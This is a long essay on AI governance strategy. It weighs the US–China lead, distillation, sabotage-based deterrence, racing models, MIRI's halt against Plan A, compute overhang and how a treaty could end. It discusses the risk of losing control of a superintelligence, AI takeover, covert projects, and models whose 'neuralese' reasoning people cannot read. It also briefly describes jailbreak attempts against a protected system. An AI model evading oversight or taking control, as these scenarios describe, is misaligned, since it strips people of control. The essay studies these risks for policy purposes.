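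If AI makes half of the work ten times faster and cannot speed up the rest, a five-year pause allows as much progress as about nine years of unaided research, while a six-month lead allows as much as eleven months. The longer period also leaves time for slow experiments, for mistakes, and for researchers who doubt a result to ask other teams to repeat the work. A company whose rivals were a few weeks behind would be under great pressure to accept a reassuring answer, especially from AI systems that it had trained and hoped to sell.

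Carlsmith concludes that restraint and AI labour should be combined. He argues that even if AI does all of the alignment work, it still matters how much time it has. He supports serious efforts to slow AI when safety requires it, though he worries that an international agreement could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He disagrees with people who would give up technical safety research and campaign only for restraint. He also notes that "AI for AI safety" could become an excuse for companies that want to continue dangerous development, and could make people complacent about the work they still have to do themselves.

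Supporters of acceleration answer that a plan for five years of joint restraint is useless if governments won't agree to it. A company can prepare now to use its lead for safety research, by deciding which safety problems to give its AI first and how people will check the answers. Those preparations would also be useful under an agreement. Racing to build the lead would conflict with an agreement, because it gives rivals a reason to hurry and leaves governments less time to negotiate.

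AI might also help governments negotiate. Carlsmith suggests that helping governments coordinate may require less capable AI than alignment research does. If so, AI systems could help design inspections and look for acceptable terms before anyone had to trust them to align their successors.

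## How much being first is worth

Plans B and C, and much of the case for acceleration, depend on one country or company being ahead. The value of a lead depends on five claims: the leader is really ahead, its lead survives copying and theft, the lead grows once AI does most AI research, the lead turns into military or economic dominance, and the winner keeps control of the AI that made it dominant. Someone who thinks each claim is 80% likely if the earlier ones hold should put the chance that all five hold at about 33%.

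### The size of the lead

Several groups have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. It also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models mostly come from China. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills, and Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports the results.

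| Who estimated it | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chinese and American models, May 2026 | At least several months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese models and closed frontier models, hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

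Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, is well behind the strongest American models at cyberattacks, although for a few days America's lead in AI seemed to have gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, the British and American testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks based on real software flaws, whereas the American models succeeded in 20 on average. It still completed the whole network attack in one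 of ten attempts, so it is dangerous to weakly defended companies.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. Even if these figures are correct, the lead can still be several months, because two models with similar average scores may differ greatly on the hardest tasks. The hacking results are probably more informative for military purposes. All the comparisons exclude unreleased models that companies use internally.

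The American lead in compute is much larger. Anthropic cites forecasts that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, but these leave out compute that China can buy, smuggle or rent. Anthropic puts the American lead in total compute at 11 to 1, assuming tighter American controls. Scott Alexander's independent estimate in Astral Codex Ten is about 10 to 1, which he considers worth one to two years.

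That ratio could change quickly. Alexander quotes projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Nvidia could sell China its advanced chips directly. The American government has since allowed some sales of one such chip, the H200, with conditions.

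### Copying and theft

If America's compute is worth a lead of one to two years, a gap of about seven months suggests that Chinese developers make up much of the difference in other ways. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that Chinese organisations use the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this, though analysts also credit Chinese companies with more efficient methods.

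Recent events are a rough test of how much copying matters. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, and on 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. The chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

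A six-month delay would extend a seven-month lead to thirteen months, just inside the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants. But the evidence comes from unnamed people close to the companies, and Z.AI may already be finding ways around the problem. In late November it released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models about three to four times its size.

The lead is also a poor guide to what would happen if the United States slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. A pause would slow China too if Kokotajlo is right that most Chinese progress comes from American sources, but it would use up the lead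 in a few months if most of that progress is homegrown. Tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves the most attention, because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to stop.

Distillation copies only a model's outputs, whereas a spy who stole the weights would have the model itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that any country could rule out such theft, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Extreme security may also deter talented researchers, and gathering a project in a few guarded places makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

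Katzke and Futerman conclude that in a race, the United States' rivals will keep pace if spies can steal its work and will have more reason to attack if they can't. A partial leak could produce some of both problems, since stolen research might keep China close without reassuring its leaders that they would catch up.

### Whether AI research would widen the lead

As AI does more of the research, America's advantage could grow in capability, as Anthropic predicts, without growing in time. Suppose America is seven months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to triple the speed of research. By the time China reaches the same level seven months later, America has made 21 months' worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability has tripled. But China now also moves three times as fast, and could match America's current level in seven months.

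The lead in months therefore grows only if China can't speed up as much. It might not be able to, because it has far fewer chips to run AI researchers on. But it might steal the new algorithms instead of doing the research itself.

Even a lead that stays at seven months could become more valuable, because the value of being first depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the exact size of the lead. In a takeoff lasting six months, America would have superintelligence before China had automated its research. In a takeoff lasting ten years, China would be seven months behind throughout, and might never face a system that it couldn't understand or counter.

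There is little sign so far that the lead is growing. In AISI's hacking tests, the gap narrowed in 2026 even as AI did more and more of the leading companies' research. This doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, because people still direct the research and the restrictions on overseas compute are new. But a country that raced now would be betting that its lead will grow, which the measurements don't yet show.

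### From a lead to dominance

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage only under two conditions. Military capability would have to increase very quickly, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. The owner would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy American cities doesn't have to accept American terms.

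Some analysts think AI could do this by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by creating an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods designed by a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both views and doubt that anyone can settle the question, because people would have to predict the inventions of something far cleverer than they are.

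Having the best models may not bring America economic dominance, because China could still be ahead in using AI. Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China accepts that its models may lag by one or two years while it spends about ten years catching up in chips, and meanwhile it puts AI into factories, robots and drones sooner than America does. This could work well if AI improves gradually, but China's robots would matter much less if America reached superintelligence during that lag.

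This is also why Alexander thinks most Chinese leaders do not expect superintelligence soon. Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't yet appear to be racing towards it. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that America's sales of advanced chips fit poorly with a race. Like Ngo, they worry that talk of a race could help cause one.

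A country may also want to be first only to prevent others from dominating it. That aim requires much less. If takeoff is slow, a country a few months behind could probably still defend itself, so it would be little safer in first place. If takeoff is fast, a country in second place could be as vulnerable as one in last.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue that a country close to AI dominance should expect other countries to sabotage its project. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with espionage and covert interference in training runs, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.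 If every country expects sabotage, none has much to gain from racing for dominance.

For the threat to work, rivals must notice the project in time, be able to stop it, and be willing to risk war. Noticing may be the easiest part because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, a huge AI project leaves traces in electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements. But rivals may not be able to tell an ordinary improvement from the start of an intelligence explosion. They would also have to stop the project before the leader copied the model's weights to another site.

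Rendall and colleagues doubt whether states would be willing to attack a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power's data centres over what looks like harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either country might take a similar risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

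Katzke and Futerman consider an attack more likely, because they assume that leaders understand what superintelligence would mean. In one war game they cite, players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. They think the leading country could avoid a serious risk of war in only three cases. Its rivals might not know what superintelligence could do, but that would remove much of the reason to race. It might hide its progress from them, but that is hard. Or its rivals might think they can still win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

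The two views differ mainly on how soon leaders would take the danger seriously. If they dismiss it until the last moment, deterrence is weak and a sprint might succeed, but if they take it seriously earlier, a lead becomes more dangerous to hold as it grows.

War could also come from misjudgement. Inspectors can count missiles, but governments have no reliable way to measure AI, so both sides might think they would win. A cyberattack could disable one side's weapons without its knowledge. Rendall and colleagues add that a country losing ground might let AI make nuclear launch decisions, much as the Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system to help ensure retaliation. And since Taiwan makes a large share of advanced chips, a race would give both powers another reason to fight over the island.

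### Keeping control of the winning AI

A country that avoided war would still have to control the superintelligence it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring military dominance should also expect a high risk of losing control of it, though they don't estimate the probability. An AI able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner's. It would also have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage, which would leave little time to test whether methods for controlling weaker systems still worked.

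Rendall and colleagues add that a race takes time and money away from safety research, makes cooperation on it harder, and encourages secrecy. Careful developers also can't protect the world alone, because the least careful one may finish first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued in 2025 that supporters of racing underestimate such risks, overestimate what a winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives.

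Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied the temptation to cut corners on safety in "Racing to the precipice" (2016), the mathematical model that Ding cites against Anthropic. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

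Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level at least *d* below the leader's. This is worthwhile only if the leader's safety level is above *d*/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader accepts a 20% risk of disaster when 0.8 ahead and a 90% risk when only 0.1 ahead.

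This supports Anthropic's view that a close race is more dangerous than a wide lead. More surprisingly, knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous in the model. The figures below are for two teams with full enmity, whose abilities fall at random between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 33% |
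| Both teams' abilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about where the teams stand would accept a sure loss of safety for an uncertain gain in speed, and in this case the trade isn't worth it. A team that knows its rival is close behind can see exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. The last two rows can switch places if the teams are less hostile to each other and closer in ability, but knowing nothing remains the safest.

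The model leaves out governments, negotiation and anything a team might learn along the way, so its percentages aren't forecasts. But it suggests that publishing accurate estimates of the gap could make a race worse. That isn't a strong objection to Plan A's transparency, because developers under a shared limit would gain much less by cutting corners.

### Power inside the winning country

The winning country might keep control of its AI and still lose the democracy it was racing to protect. Whoever commanded a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would have a similar advantage over everyone at home. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier and leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of a few people.

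One safeguard would be to build an AI that refuses unlawful orders, as a soldier should. But someone has to decide which principles override its operators' commands, and that requires public debate and legal work. A race leaves little time for either, and secrecy keeps most people out of the discussion.

Supporters of an American lead can reply that the United States at least has courts, elections and a free press, whereas a Chinese victory would put the technology directly under an authoritarian government's control. This is a good reason to prefer an American winner to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to race, because a hurried and secret project would weaken those institutions.

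### Why a country might race anyway

Even someone who accepts all these dangers might race if holding back seemed worse. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders are about to build a superintelligence and think they have a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, and they consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead on these numbers.

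The example leaves out risks that could change the answer. If going ahead also carried a 6% chance of war and a 5% chance that China won anyway, the total risk would be 21%, slightly more than the risk of holding back. The answer also changes if leaders think extinction is more than twice as bad as foreign rule. The physicist Arthur Compton took a similar view of the first atomic bomb, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

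Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials will reason like the American leaders in the example. They compare the result to "global Russian roulette", because several countries may take the gamble. If three countries each took an independent 10% risk, the combined risk to the world would be about 27%.

Katzke and Futerman answer that a country could hold back together with its rival, instead of racing or holding back alone. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, a game in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In their illustration, both countries get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

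If racing alone were worth more than 10 points, each country would do better to race, whatever the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back would then mean little without enforcement. People will therefore see a prisoner's dilemma if they think victory would be safe, lasting and benign, and a trust dilemma if they doubt it. The dangers of racing are a good reason to think the trust dilemma is closer to the truth, but for both to hold back, each government would have to believe this and believe that the other does too.

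### What an agreement would do to the balance

An agreement could also change who would win if it failed. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson examines how Plan A would divide the world's compute:

| Share of compute | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 2040, under Plan A | 35% | 20% | 45% |

Under Plan A, America's advantage over China would fall from 10 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, and China would have the best algorithms because the plan makes them public. If the deal then broke down and both countries raced, China would be much more likely to win than it is now. Davidson adds that China's industrial strength could help it win, and that Chinese dominance would probably mean a single dictator ruling the world.

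Plan A is meant to prevent such a race by letting each side destroy the other's compute. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular coded messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, under the same kind of American control. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation kept each side from striking first in the Cold War, but here it could keep a government from destroying a cheater's data centres, because the cheater would then destroy that government's data centres.

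The threat would also favour the United States. Each country would keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in about the same proportions as before the deal. If the United States cheated and both sides destroyed the active data centres, China's compute would fall from about half that of the United States to a tenth. Enforcing the deal would therefore widen the US lead, whichever country had cheated. China would still keep the algorithms and probably the chip technology it had acquired in the meantime.

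Both would suffer enormous damage. To prevent a quick recovery, they would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well, which by the 2030s would mean most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the threat without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but an error in detecting a violation could then wreck both economies before anyone could intervene.

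If Europe or another power caught up, the arrangement would become even harder. The United States might not be able to reach all of Europe's data centres and would then have to trust China to destroy the rest, so China and Europe could cheat together.

Davidson nevertheless supports the basic idea of Plan A. He thinks it reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, but he would like a version that changes the balance less. A treaty that limited the number of new chips could keep each country's share closer to what it is today, though China might see less reason to sign.

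The table also shows that the rest of the world would have a larger share of compute in 2040 than either the United States or China. If those countries sided with the United States after the deal broke down, together they would have 80% of the compute, as much as the United States has alone before the deal. They would have to act together to use it, and some of them might stay neutral or side with China. No single country could count on dominating the others with its own compute, so it would be harder for anyone to win a race outright.

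## Why the speed of development after a pause matters

Davidson's worry about who would win if an agreement broke down is part of the larger question of how fast AI would advance after an agreement ended. MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both postpone the takeoff to superintelligence without ruling it out permanently. How much safer the delay makes the world depends partly on how long the takeoff lasts.

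### A long pause and a short takeoff

Suppose governments stop AI development for thirty years, after which companies race to superintelligence in six months. Alignment researchers get thirty years to prepare, but only six months with the systems that could take over. If governments instead pause for five years and then spread the development of superintelligence over ten years, researchers get about half as much time in total, but twenty times as long with advanced systems. They can study how each generation misbehaves before anyone builds the next, and each generation can help with the research. The second plan is better if the most important lessons come from advanced systems, but worse if alignment mainly needs better theory, which people could work out with today's models.

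In the online discussion of MIRI's draft agreement, a supporter of Plan A argued that MIRI put too much weight on the length of the halt, because alignment research needs money, talent, compute and capable AI systems to experiment on as well as time. The supporter thought the number of years developers can spend on safety during takeoff matters most, and that going from almost none to several would greatly improve the odds. A defender of the halt agreed that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, but didn't see how this favours Plan A. If governments control AI firmly enough to choose the pace now, the defender argued, they can pause for thirty years and then choose a slow takeoff.

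The defender made one exception for the possibility that politics could change so much in thirty years that nobody could choose the pace any more. The supporter of Plan A thought this was the main point, because such agreements had often broken down in their team's war games.

If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 46% chance of lasting fifteen years, long enough for a five-year pause and a ten-year takeoff. It has only about a 13% chance of lasting the forty years needed for a thirty-year pause and the same takeoff. If the annual risk is 1%, those chances rise to 86% and 67%, and the thirty-year pause looks much more reasonable. Nobody knows the true rate, and it probably wouldn't stay constant.

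A long pause might also leave the world better able to handle AI. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement hoped that by 2126 the great powers would be as friendly as France and Germany are today, and could then restart development slowly. A co-author of the plan replied that even a very slow takeoff after such a pause would bring much less benefit if AI had not advanced or done much useful work in the meantime. The project also doubts that raising human intelligence would solve the problem, because smarter people might build superintelligence sooner.

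Similar reasoning applies to when a pause should begin. A five-year pause delays superintelligence by about five years whenever it happens. Carlsmith and Plan A would hold the pause back until AI can do much of the research, but MIRI fears that governments that waited that long would stop too late. Governments could partly satisfy both sides by signing an agreement early and pausing late. A member of the AI Futures Project would like a deal to start well before an intelligence explosion is under way, because covert projects are much more worrying after that. An early start would also give inspectors years of practice before the capability ceiling approached the dangerous level.

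### The dry-tinder calculation

Governments that choose a slow takeoff also have to keep it slow, which is harder if chips accumulate in the meantime. In his July 2026 essay for Forethought, a research organisation, Davidson compares these accumulated chips, or compute overhang, to dry tinder. In his analogy, a city stops a fire outside its gates and then builds huge structures of dry wood to study and guide the flames. If the fire gets in anyway, it spreads much faster than it would have at first.

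Plan A holds back software from about 2030 while the stock of chips keeps growing. Davidson takes the growth rates from the plan's supplement, which gives them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). From 2030 to 2033, compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, for a total of 2.1, or roughly 100-fold. One more year at that rate and six at about 0.2 add 1.9, or roughly another 100-fold. By 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030.

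The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By 2033 compute would have risen tenfold twice, making the explosion 25 times (5 × 5) faster. By 2040 it would have risen tenfold four times, making the explosion 625 times (5⁴) faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and about fourteen hours in 2040.

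All these inputs are estimates, and the result is very sensitive to the fivefold figure:

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | A year shrinks to, in 2033 | A year shrinks to, in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3 times | 6 weeks | 4½ days |
| 5 times (the project's estimate) | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 10 times | 4 days | 53 minutes |

The growth of compute matters less. The supplement gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for the later period. With the fivefold figure, an explosion in 2040 would last about a day and a half at the low end of that range and about five hours at the high end.

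One reader of Davidson's essay objected that some steps, such as an experiment that takes a week to produce a result, can't be sped up by adding chips. If such steps made up 5% of the original year, the explosion would take about a month in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. The assumption that ten times the compute gives five times the speed already allows for some bottlenecks, but that ratio may not hold through four tenfold increases. Fourteen hours is therefore better read as an extreme case than as a forecast. Even 19 days would leave governments very little time to react.

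The starting figure of a year is also uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates what would happen if AI took over software research while compute stayed constant. It gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten would. It also assumes a 40% chance that progress would not keep accelerating.

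*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion, because finding better algorithms takes compute. The paper studies METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks would take a person. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and in the model, slower growth in compute also slows progress in algorithms. If the model is right, a world that held compute constant would have no explosion. But a world that had stockpiled chips for ten years could still advance very suddenly if it used them all for AI research.

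The dry-tinder argument should worry optimists more than pessimists. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction is only 10%, Plan A could create a new danger.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% without a deal, 10% if Plan A holds and 60% if it breaks down. The plan then reduces the total risk as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 60%. If the three risks are instead 10%, 3% and 40%, the plan helps only if the chance of a breakdown is below about 19%.

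Banned algorithms, like chips, could speed up AI development after a pause. Under Plan A, regulators decide which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could use years of banned discoveries almost at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough compute for a very fast intelligence explosion. A government that feared one of them might start one would be tempted to start first.

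Opponents of a pause sometimes argue that racing ahead avoids a compute overhang, because chips can't pile up if development never stops, and AI then improves gradually. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that racing can also lead to a sudden jump. If training takes far more chips than running the finished model, developers can use the same chips afterwards to run many copies. The first very capable AI might also find much more efficient designs. A data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb, so there is a lot of room for improvement. Racing therefore has its own overhang, though a smaller one than Plan A would have after ten years of building data centres.

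### Improving AI through hardware or software

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. It resembles Plan A*. Davidson leans towards starting this way, but isn't sure it is safer.

The main drawback is that AI systems' reasoning might be harder for people to read. With plenty of compute, developers can reach high capability with very large models that reason in ordinary language. With less compute, they may have to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. Davidson considers this a serious cost. But he expects that people will eventually have to align such systems anyway, and asks which AI should help them do it. Plan A would provide highly capable helpers whose reasoning people can read, while the helpers under his alternative would also be readable but weaker.

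More chips would also allow more alignment research. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander imagines AI systems doing tens of billions of researcher-years of this work once people can trust them to do it honestly. A cap on compute would greatly reduce that number, which would remove some of the benefit of a longer pause.

Software also leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does. Davidson suggests that developers could limit the leaks by improving their security, preferring algorithms that need a great deal of compute, and designing their software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other chips.

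His main argument for starting with software is that governments could change their minds. If they found that they couldn't align neuralese models, they could build more data centres and switch to Plan A's approach, though this would take a while. A government that started with hardware and then found that it couldn't detect cheating fast enough would have to destroy extremely valuable data centres and factories, and their owners would resist.

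Plan A's designers also appeal to reversibility but reach the opposite conclusion because they are thinking of leaked algorithms. Davidson is right that a data centre which is physically easy to switch off may be politically hard to give up. But a switch from software to hardware would be less clean than he suggests, since the new chips would run all the algorithms researchers had found in the meantime.

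Much depends on whether governments can slow algorithmic progress while compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws on a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which found that the most important algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. The transformer needed about a sixth of the previous design's compute in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and about one twenty-eighth at 10¹⁷ FLOP. As training runs grew between 2017 and 2025, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they would have become only about 155 times as efficient.

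Slower efficiency gains make a cap on compute look more effective. At the rate of progress MIRI assumed, developers would need a little under six years to match the largest training runs of late 2025 while staying within its compute limit. If efficiency instead improves 155-fold in eight years, doubling about every 13 months, they would need almost ten years. Governments would then have less reason to restrict research.

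But it makes Plan A look harder to carry out. Under the plan, the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² in 2035 while regulators hold back algorithms. Bigger runs make good ideas easier to notice. Forethought gives the example of a world that had never discovered the transformer. Even a badly made transformer would now be perhaps 100 times as efficient as the older design, so researchers would be unlikely to overlook it. Larger runs might also make new kinds of algorithm worth using.

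The evidence is strongest for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It is much less clear for reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. The slower rate also comes from training runs far smaller than MIRI's limit and depends heavily on one invention, the transformer. If the 60-fold estimate from MIRI's governance team is closer to the truth, ten years is far too optimistic.

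### The reply, and a plan with far fewer chips

The AI Futures Project knew about the overhang before it published Plan A, because Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes Davidson's criticism as constructive. As thezvi notes, the project's main answer is that the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres would deter anyone from misusing the chips.

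The project also argues that secret development would be difficult. In the comments on thezvi's review, a defender of the plan pointed out that research on legal chips would be public and regulated, and that a secret project would have trouble staying hidden and would struggle to get help from the expert-level AI that legal projects had trained. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of cheating, but not to the fear that governments will openly abandon the deal and race with chips they already own.

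One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and has much more confidence in governments' ability to control chips and factories. The commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a method for making its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter, but standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to deal with. By the time it has discussed the matter with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it.

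The commenter would therefore dismantle the chip industry, an option MIRI had considered, and disperse its expert teams. The commenter thinks that if the deal then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to train frontier AI again and could use that time to revive the agreement.

One of Plan A's authors replied that this alternative might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make covert projects more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage when legal projects have billions, but it could give a large advantage in a world with hardly any other chips. By 2040, a covert project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

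The commenter answered that hidden chips would probably wear out after about five years. A secret project would also have to build robots and more chips where other countries could see them, whereas a cheater under Plan A could take over existing data centres and robots. The AI Futures Project has modelled covert projects, but the author didn't think the answer was obvious either way. The choice depends on whether an agreement is more likely to fail through an open breakdown or a secret project.

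### How an agreement could end

An agreement that keeps the overhang small could still end in a sprint if all its limits were lifted at once. In the discussion of MIRI's draft, the supporter of Plan A objected that MIRI had no good exit plan, because its halt would slow the research that could make an exit safe. The draft's defender replied that the governing body could relax the rules once researchers had produced credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. The defender thought a more specific plan would be guesswork and that people who knew more should decide later.

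*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) examines arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement of 2015. None of them specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Most of their exit clauses cover a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke assumes that NATO members and China have signed an agreement capping training compute, and that no member can remotely shut down another's chips. Members would relax the agreement by raising the cap in steps, and the size of the steps would help set the speed of the takeoff. Starting from MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, members would take nine years to reach the largest training runs of late 2025 if they doubled the cap every year, and less than three if they raised it tenfold every year.

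Finke rates the possible conditions for raising the cap by four standards. The most important is accuracy, or whether a condition tracks the real danger. Preserving national sovereignty comes next, followed by ease of verification and successful precedent.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verification | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
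| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A fixed end date for the limits is simple and familiar, but it could produce the sprint that supporters of a slow takeoff fear. Companies would spend the preceding months preparing to train much larger models. They could also concentrate their lobbying on the vote to renew the limits.

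Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for raising the cap, but governments would have to decide how to measure it. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system, and nobody succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

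A period without accidents would be easier to recognise, but it would provide little evidence about the safety of more powerful systems. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

A council of experts could judge whether AI was safe enough, but governments might weigh the dangers differently. One might care most about unemployment and another about rogue AI, and both might be reluctant to let outsiders decide. A single global project could develop AI more cautiously than competing companies do. But if the agreement could end only after a particular country joined the project, that country could keep the limits in place by staying out.

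Finke therefore recommends that governments postpone the decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, which the members would have to accept. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study the damage to the ozone layer before they knew which limits they wanted. They agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops much faster, so Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

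If the members couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country that wanted to race could block every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the limits to expire. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could veto any relaxation, so the limits could last too long. If ending them too early is the greater danger, governments should prefer MIRI's rule.

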